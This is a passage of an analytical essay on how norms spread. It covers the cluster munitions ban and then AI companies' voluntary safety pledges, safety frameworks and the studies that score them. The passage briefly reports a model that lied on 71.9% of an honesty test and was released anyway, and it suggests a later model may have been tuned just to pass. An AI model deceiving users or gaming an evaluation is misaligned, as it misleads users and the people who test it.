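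The main rival explanation is domestic politics, for which Petrova cites *Unacceptable harm*, John Borrie's UNIDIR history of the negotiations. Brown's party had done badly in local elections at the start of May and lost a parliamentary seat six days before the announcement, so a popular decision would have been welcome. This may well explain the timing, but it doesn't explain why giving up the M85 would be popular, unless many voters already thought the weapon was wrong.

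Military indifference fits the record less well, given the defence ministry's resistance. But the treaty had also become easier to join. Article 21 allows members to fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions. Without it, Britain would have had to choose between the convention and joint operations with the United States.

Japan, Poland and Romania offer a partial check on the entrapment argument because they attended the Oslo meeting but refused to endorse its declaration. Poland and Romania never joined the convention, as we would expect of governments that had not committed themselves in public. Japan did join, so entrapment is evidently not the only reason governments join.

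Entrapment can also wear off. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners and American politicians drew successive US administrations into a long argument about the harm landmines do, until the Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would follow almost all of the landmine ban. Later administrations went back to mines. Britain, by contrast, had turned its promise into law by 2010, and a new government would find a statute much harder to disown than its predecessor's speeches.

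### Praise as well as shame

Petrova's second study, *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019), covers many governments and both weapons. Petrova argues that early in these two cascades, governments joined because they wanted to be leaders, and campaigners encouraged them by praising those that stepped forward. In the usual account of a cascade, by contrast, campaigners shame the laggards while other governments copy their peers.

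In Petrova's account, opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped the norm against cluster munitions emerge. Scholars usually hold that a norm emerges either because great powers back it or in spite of their resistance. Petrova argues that a norm can also emerge because of their resistance, since others can take the leading roles when the great powers stay out.

The campaign used both methods in its 2008 press releases, which Petrova lists among the sources. In February the Cluster Munition Coalition accused nine governments of trying to weaken the draft treaty to benefit the United States. In September it announced that Africa "continues to lead the way".

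Petrova's supplement to the study counts supporters at each stage.

| Stage | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Breakaway talks announced | about 30 (April 1996) | 30 (November 2006) |
| First conference | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
| Later declarations | 97 (June 1997) | 65 (May 2007), 82 (February 2008) |
| Treaty opened for signature | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
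| A year later | 130 | 104 |

Petrova places the tipping point at the first row, when about 15% of states supported a ban. That is less than half the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink give, but the two figures don't really conflict, because Petrova's marks when a government decided to start separate negotiations. If Canada and Norway had waited another six months, the "tipping point" would have been higher. The table does support Petrova's claim that campaigners and a few governments "engineered" these cascades. For example, support for an agreement on cluster munitions went from 8 states to 30 within ten days of a conference in November 2006, when two declarations gave governments something to sign.

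The counts combine support for different texts, as the AI summit totals do, but the cluster munition commitment mostly became more demanding as the number of states rose. The Oslo Declaration covered only cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm", while the treaty that 94 states signed banned nearly all cluster munitions. This makes it less likely that support grew because the text was watered down, although the concession on joint operations did make the treaty easier for allies of the United States to accept.

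Praise makes signatures harder to interpret. A government that owns no cluster munitions can be called a leader without giving anything up, and many early supporters were in that position. Praise is also weak evidence of how a government will behave once the praise stops. Britain's decision is more convincing because Britain had a stockpile and a defence ministry that wanted to keep part of it.

### What governments say when accused

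Once a treaty exists, governments' responses to accusations provide a second kind of evidence. A government that denies using a banned weapon disputes the facts but not the rule. One that offers an excuse, such as having run out of alternatives, admits the act but still treats it as needing an excuse. One that claims an exception argues that the rule doesn't apply to this case. All three accept the norm, at least in public. A government rejects the norm only if it says that the weapon is legitimate and the rule is mistaken.

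A concession of this kind can be very weak evidence of conduct. In July 2023 Vladimir Putin called the use of cluster munitions a crime and said that Russia had not used them in Ukraine, although its forces had been firing them there since the first days of the invasion. The denial suggests that Putin expected an admission to be damaging, but it doesn't suggest any restraint.

Governments outside a treaty can also answer that they never joined it. That answer settles whether they have a legal duty, but not whether they think the weapon is wrong.

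*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2018) makes a related distinction between application disputes, in which governments argue about whether or how a norm covers a particular situation, and validity disputes, in which they argue about whether the norm is right at all. American government lawyers disputed application in 2002 when they argued that certain brutal interrogation methods fell short of torture, without defending torture itself. Japan disputed the validity of the ban on commercial whaling and in 2019 left the commission that maintains it.

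Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over how to apply a norm leave the norm itself unquestioned, whereas disputes over its validity often weaken it over time. The later book *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) adds that norms stay robust under application disputes as long as these disputes don't become permanent. In the book's contemporary cases, challengers began attacking the norm itself when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. The challengers' relative power mattered more in the historical cases.

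### The American transfers to Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. Neither country had joined the convention, so neither was breaking it, but American officials still defended the decision at length. They said they had put it off for as long as they could, that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells, and that fewer than 3% of these bomblets would fail to explode. Ukraine had also promised in writing not to fire them into cities and to record where they landed.

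These excuses and claimed exceptions make the transfers an application dispute only if the norm is that armies should avoid littering land with unexploded bomblets. The American officials accepted that norm and argued about a hard case. They plainly did not accept the convention's own norm, which is that no circumstances justify the weapon. An analyst has to write the norm down before classifying the dispute, or they will end up using whichever version is more convenient.

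The convention's members differed in their reactions. Canada, New Zealand and Spain said that they opposed the weapon. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pointed out that his country had joined a treaty that discourages its use. The German government said it was sure that its American friends had not taken the decision lightly. NATO took no position because not all its allies had joined the convention, although 23 of the 31 had at the time. NE Herald's *Record civilian cluster munitions victims as experts urge global ban* reports that Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said campaigners were "appalled".

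Silence is easier to interpret here than in most cases because Article 21 also requires members to do their best to discourage other countries from using cluster munitions. A member that said nothing about the transfers did not publicly do what it had promised, though it may have been protecting its relations with Washington or Kyiv, or may have objected in private.

Since then the American exception has started to look permanent. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German version of the main findings of *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*. Only Russia also voted against it. Three months earlier, Israel had signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. Voting against the resolution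 does not quite declare the norm wrong, and a new administration had taken office since 2023. Still, officials then described the exception as a painful necessity, whereas the current administration has voted against the resolution and is buying more of the weapon.

Bulgaria, a member of the convention, may soon face a test of its commitment to the ban. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, with a Bulgarian company among the firms handling the transfer. No member is known to have made a forbidden transfer since the treaty took effect in 2010. The Bulgarian government's decision on the shipment would be better evidence of that commitment than its next vote for the resolution.

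### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the convention, the government gave notice that September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions. Its ministers argued that Russia used them, that they were effective against a large attacking force, and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out a useful weapon in advance.

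This was a validity dispute because Lithuania said, in effect, that an unconditional ban was a mistake for a country in its position. It did not deny anything or ask for an exception, and it followed the exit procedure, as did the states that later left the landmine treaty.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) called Lithuania's withdrawal a major setback, and a Cluster Munition Coalition press release for Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) warned of a domino effect. No other state has left the convention. But twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, Lithuania and three neighbours made a joint announcement about leaving the landmine treaty, so counting departures from the cluster munition convention alone may miss a wider effect.

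The members' collective language was milder. A July 2026 working paper for their review conference in Laos lists "the withdrawal of a State Party" among recent challenges to the norm and calls for a "principled response", but does not name Lithuania (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Another paper for the same conference describes the withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). That is legally correct, but it does not address Lithuania's question of whether the ban still makes sense for a state that borders Russia.

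Other member states are now asking the same question. The essay *Withdrawal symptoms* traces the claim that mines and cluster munitions have had "an enormous battlefield effect" in Ukraine through debates in Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Britain. In Norway, which launched the negotiations, the chair of parliament's foreign affairs and defence committee has described the two weapons as the most potent means of protecting freedom. All five countries are still members. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, supporters of the ban should worry more about these arguments than about the American excuses of 2023.

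### 112 members or 124 countries

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* gives the convention 112 full members and 12 signatories, states that signed but have never ratified. The two make 124, and the sources describe that total in different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) calls all 124 countries members. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) separates the groups in its text, but a heading says that two-thirds of the world's countries have joined. Measured against the 193 members of the United Nations, 112 is 58% and 124 is 64%. (Both are slightly too high, because a few members of the convention, such as Niue, are not in the UN.)

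The 12 states that have signed but not ratified the convention have not accepted its duties. Signing closed when the convention came into force in August 2010, so each has had at least 16 years to ratify. Their signatures are now better evidence of stalled adoption than of support.

Adding the groups together also hides movement between them. When Nigeria, a signatory, ratified in 2023, the number of states bound by the treaty rose by one, but the combined total did not change. It also hid later departures and arrivals. The total was 124 in both 2023 and 2026, although Lithuania had become the first state to withdraw from the convention and Vanuatu had joined.

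The Monitor's summary is slightly inconsistent. It reports that 138 states voted for the UN resolution in December 2025, including 25 that are not parties. The other 113 would have to be parties, but there are only 112, so the summary probably counts some signatories as parties.

The record of conduct is cleaner. Since 2008 nobody has reported or alleged that a member used cluster munitions. The confirmed users in 2025 and the first half of 2026 were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all of them outside the convention. Someone also used them in Mali, a member, but the Monitor could not establish who. As with landmines, much of this restraint came from countries that had no stocks to give up. The 42 members that had stocks, about a third of the 124, have destroyed all they reported, which came to 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets.

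## Scoring what AI companies publish

Outsiders judge AI companies mostly by what they publish, because the companies have nothing like a weapons stockpile that an observer could count. Several groups have scored these publications, some against the companies' pledges and others against standards the groups set themselves. A company's documents are better evidence of its conduct than its signature on a pledge, but writing a good document is still much easier than following it.

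### What the companies promised

The White House commitments of 2023 contain eight promises. The first is that companies will "red-team" their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find how they could cause harm. Both company staff and independent experts would do this, paying particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias.

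Companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, to give only staff who needed model weights access to them, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The other four promises were to mark AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what models can and can't do, to research risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

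The two main groups of signatories accepted slightly different terms. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments about models more powerful than any then released, while the eight that signed in September made commitments about models more powerful than each company's own best. On a literal reading, a September signatory that never built a stronger model had promised very little about its models.

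At Seoul in 2024, companies repeated most of this list and added the promises about thresholds and safety frameworks. They also agreed to give specific examples of intolerable risks, assign staff and resources to the work, and publicly explain any change in their approach. Under a definition at the end of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The White House text has no comparable standard, so anyone scoring companies against it must first decide what counts as keeping a promise.

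### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

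| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% (23% in the detailed tables) |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

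The 92% average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

The two figures for model weights differ because of Palantir, a data analysis company. Wang and colleagues don't consider it a frontier developer, so they give it full marks by default in their detailed tables, but they score it zero in their headline figure of 17%. On the headline count, 11 of the 16 companies published no evidence of protecting their weights. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats.

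Companies scored best where points were easiest to earn. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. All 16 also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only five published tests for severe risks, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a standing arrangement to give the government non-public information about their models.

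### How a promise becomes a score

Internal red-teaming shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised to do it in areas "including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". Wang and colleagues turned this promise into two conditions. A company had to distinguish its internal red-teaming from external red-teaming, and the internal red-teaming had to cover at least those three areas. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

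Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero, because its documents did not show that the exercises covered the three areas. Nvidia scored one because it described an internal team that tested for misuse, societal risks and security problems. Seven of the 16 companies earned the point. Each point adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's overall score, so one more sentence in a Salesforce report might have raised its score from 50% to 53%.

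The scoring also required judgement. Amazon earned the point for stating that its staff manually red-team its systems, while Adobe missed it because it was unclear which areas its testing covered. A stricter scorer could easily have denied Amazon the point too.

Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. If each had awarded points at random to roughly half of the pairs, they would have agreed on about half. A gap of a few percentage points between two companies therefore means little, but such disagreement is unlikely to explain the gap between OpenAI's 83% and Adobe's 37%.

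### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The September signatories may have joined because others had, and then put little effort into keeping the promises. Another possible explanation is that the White House wrote the commitments for frontier developers, and much of the text didn't fit a company such as Adobe.

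The detailed scores allow a rough test of the second explanation, that some promises fit the September companies poorly. Marking audio and images and protecting model weights are the two promises that most obviously don't apply to every company. Without them, the July group averages 68% and the September group 40%, so the gap grows from 24 points to 28. Four of the September signatories (Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce) had their own general-purpose language models, which makes them a fairer comparison. They average 47% on the remaining indicators, still 21 points behind the July group, so poor fit explains perhaps a quarter of the 28-point gap.

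The gap between the groups on rewards for reporting flaws is even harder to explain this way, because nearly any software company can offer such rewards. The July group earned 71% of the available points for this promise, and the September group earned 6%.

This doesn't show that late signatories lacked conviction. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, the same as Adobe. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and averaged 74%. Membership earned them two of the 30 points, for sharing information. Most were also either large companies that could afford staff to write safety documents or companies, such as Anthropic, that had made safety part of their identity.

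The date of signing may therefore reflect the kind of company that signed, which would be a selection effect like those in the human rights studies. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the July companies' existing business practices were closer to the commitments. The September companies may have tried less hard, or they may have had fewer safety staff and less practice at publishing, but their documents can't show which.

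### Could secrecy explain the gaps?

Companies can reply that a missing document doesn't mean a broken promise. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and a company may have no right to publish what it has told a government in confidence. Wang and colleagues accept much of this and point out that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments.

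The Seoul companies' pledge allows them to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments, but the public can't see whether they do.

However, secrecy could explain only part of the missing evidence. The 16 companies missed 224 of the 480 available points. They missed 67 of these, or 30%, on protecting weights and sharing information, where secrecy is the most plausible explanation. Adding every point missed on red-teaming raises the share to 44%.

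Secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the other missed points. A company can't reward outsiders for reporting flaws without telling them about the reward. Another 40 of the missed points were for public reporting, where a company that stays silent breaks its promise (although companies could withhold dangerous test results).

Even for model weights, at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-threat programme, evidently judging that this would not help thieves. Still, the 17% measures only how much companies have published about protecting their weights, and their actual protection could be much better or worse.

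### Who has published a safety framework

Anyone can check the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework simply by counting the frameworks. Four companies have joined the original 16 signatories since the summit, making 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

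| Headquarters | Signatories | Framework published by December 2025 | No framework in METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | 3 | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that six of the eight companies in the last column failed to publish. It doesn't mention IBM or Samsung, so their status is less certain. The total may also have risen during 2026, since California and the European Union now expect such documents from some developers. Twelve of 20 is best treated as a minimum for late 2026.

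Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones had. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had neither signed nor published. On this evidence, the practice has spread well among American companies but hasn't reached the key companies in China.

The Seoul pledge did not prompt all 12 frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and OpenAI published its own that December. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the summit, quite possibly with the pledge in mind. The other nine came afterwards, as we would expect if the pledge or its deadline mattered.

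### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR checked the 12 frameworks for nine common elements. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will test its models. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A dangerous model could pass tests that don't do this.

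Only six of the 12 published frameworks fully reflect the Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks stay above the threshold. These six, from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have conditions for halting both development and deployment. In total, nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. The six companies that cover both are less than a third of the 20 signatories.

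A check for common elements can't distinguish a firm commitment from a weak one. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to do this by grading the same companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

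Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework.

These scores are low partly because they measure AI companies against methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But comparing the companies with one another also shows a large gap. A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. Companies in a norm cascade should be copying one another, and this gap suggests that they have mostly copied the idea of having a framework and much less of what the best ones contain.

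The two assessments also show how much the results depend on the scoring method. METR credits nine frameworks with provisions on the timing or frequency of tests, but Stelling and colleagues give seven of the 12 a score of 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. At least four frameworks must therefore have received credit from METR and 10% or less from Stelling and colleagues.

Vague wording makes it hard to establish that a company has broken its own framework. Many frameworks set a threshold at "meaningful uplift", meaning significant extra help to someone planning an attack, without specifying how much help is meaningful. Meta's most serious threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta could argue that the threshold doesn't apply once a competitor's model can enable the same attack. Under xAI's framework, the company "may" temporarily shut down a system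 if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so xAI decides both whether the risks meet that description and how to respond.

OpenAI shows that more precise wording is possible. It sets one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but an outsider with the right data could at least argue that OpenAI had crossed the threshold.

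None of the 12 frameworks scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be sensible while companies are still learning which safeguards work. But the Seoul companies agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold has been breached. A company whose threshold is too vague to test has therefore already fallen short of its pledge, even if nobody can show that its models crossed the threshold.

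### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than the pledges. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute campaigns on AI risk and says it wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety frameworks |
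|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Like the other two studies, the index puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. This is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on one group's criteria, but all three rely heavily on published documents, so they would all favour a company that publishes a lot of them. Every company did badly on preventing existential catastrophe, where the best grade in the table was D+.

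A company's overall grade is a poor guide to whether it has kept a particular pledge. The reviewers also considered military work, for example, which none of the Seoul promises restricts. The top-ranked companies also kept their positions even though the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but the list of indicators has changed over time, and Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition with 33. The survey provides one small sign that reputational pressure works. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the December 2025 edition. However, a company can answer a survey with little effort and without changing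 how it builds models.

### Practice, earlier conduct and the effect of signing

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company does what its documents say. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues mention this case as a reason for caution about their own scores. Conversely, a company with careful engineers but few published documents would score badly. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company's practices match its score, but a reader of public documents usually can't.

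The scores also don't show what companies were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, and part of their search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signatures. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on its role in a task force, documented in a source from 2019. Salesforce was correctly credited with doing something the pledge asks for, but it didn't start doing it because of a pledge it signed four years later.

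Wang and colleagues also did not score any companies that had not signed, so their 53% average has no comparison group. The AI Safety Index includes both kinds of company. Z.ai and Alibaba, two roughly comparable Chinese developers, scored 0.88 and 0.87, though only Z.ai signed at Seoul. Mistral, another Seoul signatory, scored lower than DeepSeek, which never signed. A handful of companies can't settle the matter, but these results give no sign that a Seoul signature by itself goes with better practice.

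A better study would score signatories and comparable non-signatories on the same indicators before and after the pledge. Suppose signatories rose from 35% to 53% and non-signatories from 20% to 38%. Both groups would have improved by 18 points, with no visible effect from signing. If non-signatories had improved by only 5 points, the pledge might explain the 13-point difference. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites, so a researcher would have to reconstruct the earlier scores from web archives.

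## What AI companies do when a commitment becomes costly

A company's safety framework doesn't show whether the company would follow it when doing so would hurt its business. This can only be observed when a model crosses a threshold, a deadline arrives or a rival pulls ahead. The leading AI companies have faced such situations several times since early 2025. They have loosened or stretched some of their promises, but they have also held back models they could have been selling.

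### What a delay can show

A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for an insincere actor to imitate. Suppose two companies sign the same pledge, one because it cares about the risk and the other only to look as if it does. The invented numbers below illustrate how the two would behave.

| Act | Gain in reputation | Cost | Value of lower risk to the sincere company | Sincere company's total | Insincere company's total |
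|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the pledge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay for an outside test | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Delay a release | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Both companies sign, so their signatures don't distinguish them. Only the sincere one pays for a test or delays a release. If $b$ is the gain in reputation, $c$ the cost and $v$ the value a company places on lowering the risk, it will delay when $b + v$ is greater than $c$. For the insincere company $v$ is zero, so a delay separates the two only if

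$$b < c < b + v$$

This can fail in two ways. After a scandal, $b$ might rise from 3 to 6 because customers and regulators are watching, and then the insincere company would delay too. Or $v$ might fall from 4 to 1 because a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, and then even the sincere company would not delay. Most arguments about the cases below are about $b$ or $v$.

### Rivals as a reason to change the rules

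In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI had committed to keeping certain safeguards on high-risk models, and in that situation keeping them would have meant losing customers to a less careful rival. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

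Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI alone decides whether the clause's conditions are met, which is a real weakness. But OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which would at least leave a dated record that is missing when a company quietly stops following a rule.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment under certain conditions. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

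Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and explained it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). To keep the original commitment, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers at the next levels, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar.

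The company's justification was mainly about $v$. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited slow government action and ambiguous results from tests of dangerous capabilities. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either.

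The argument about competitors is stronger for some risks than for others. If a rival is six months behind, a pause can postpone a new danger by up to six months, which may help a lot if defenders use the time. A pause achieves much less if the rival is level or already ahead. Any company can also make this argument, so two companies can each sincerely cite the other as the reason for carrying on.

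Anthropic tried to limit this by promising to delay if it has a clear lead or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards. Both promises apply only to models that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Neither promise covers the case the argument is about, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

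Like the states that left the landmine treaty, Anthropic changed its commitment openly and gave reasons, which kept its Seoul promise to explain any change in its approach. But it had also promised at Seoul to halt any model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, with no exception for what rivals did. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

A related change concerned which promises the law could enforce. In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the watchdog Midas Project describes how Anthropic prepared for SB 53, a California law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says it handles statutes in separate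 documents because they define catastrophic risk in their own ways. That may be true, but the effect resembles what Hathaway found with the torture convention, where repressive governments accepted the treaty but avoided the clause that somebody might use against them.

### Late reports and disputed thresholds

Gallagher's account also covers four alleged breaches by other companies. The Midas Project exists to find such breaches, so its selection is one-sided. It is also the only source for xAI's missed deadline. The third column is an estimate of what compliance would have required.

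| Company and date | Commitment | Likely cost of keeping it | What the company did | Its justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | To publish a safety framework by the Seoul deadline | Some staff time | Published a draft consisting largely of placeholders, then a fuller version six months late | None that Gallagher reports |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Retraining the model or holding it back | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the rule did not apply |
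| OpenAI, February 2026 | To add safeguards against misaligned behaviour to models rated High for cybersecurity | More safeguards or a later release | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that it acknowledged might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
| Google, February 2026 | To evaluate a model again after "a material increase in performance" | Perhaps a week's delay | Released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing new evaluations | It ran on a model that Google had already evaluated |

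The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of these to keep and in some ways the most informative. A framework takes little effort to write, so even an insincere company should publish one on time if it expects anyone to mind a delay. xAI evidently didn't expect much trouble, so its delay is evidence about the pressure from its peers as well as about the company. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, which fits the same pattern.

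Google's updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it was based on. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. A Google spokesperson said the company had run additional safety evaluations before the launch. If it did, Google may have kept its promise to test and failed only to publish the results. That would be a smaller breach, but outsiders could not have checked this at the time.

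In three of the four cases, the company argued that the rule did not cover the model, not that the rule was a mistake. Governments accused of breaking a weapons ban often do the same, and in doing so they at least concede that the rule exists. But in AI, nobody has the authority to decide these disputes before a model ships. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that OpenAI's wording had not been ambiguous, but by then customers were already using the model.

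xAI's next move is harder to read. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the honesty test, a point below the limit. Perhaps the threshold pushed xAI to make the model more honest, which is what a threshold is for. It may also have tuned the model until it passed.

### Safeguards switched on and releases held back

The best-documented case of a company keeping such a commitment dates from May 2025, when Anthropic activated stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. Its policy required them for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did not know whether its models had crossed that line. It could have used the uncertainty to justify waiting, but instead it applied the safeguards because of that uncertainty.

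The safeguards include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky says Anthropic had to run the filters cheaply, deal with customers blocked by mistake, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partners who sold access to the models ran the filters too. He believes the company would not have reached this level of protection without something very like its old policy. More than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had paid for a precaution that may have been unnecessary, an expense that an insincere company would have tried to avoid.

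Even in this case, Anthropic amended its policy in the same month, which made the new security standard easier to meet just as it came into force. Under the amendment, the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risks in question.

In 2025, OpenAI was about to release a model that anyone could download, but delayed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. This is a good reason for caution, but OpenAI was going to give the weights away, so the delay probably cost it less revenue than holding back a model it sells.

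According to The Next Web, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, Mythos, from the public in 2026 before releasing it. The June release had added safeguards, and an Anthropic executive called it "deliberately more conservative". No published threshold seems to have required the company to wait.

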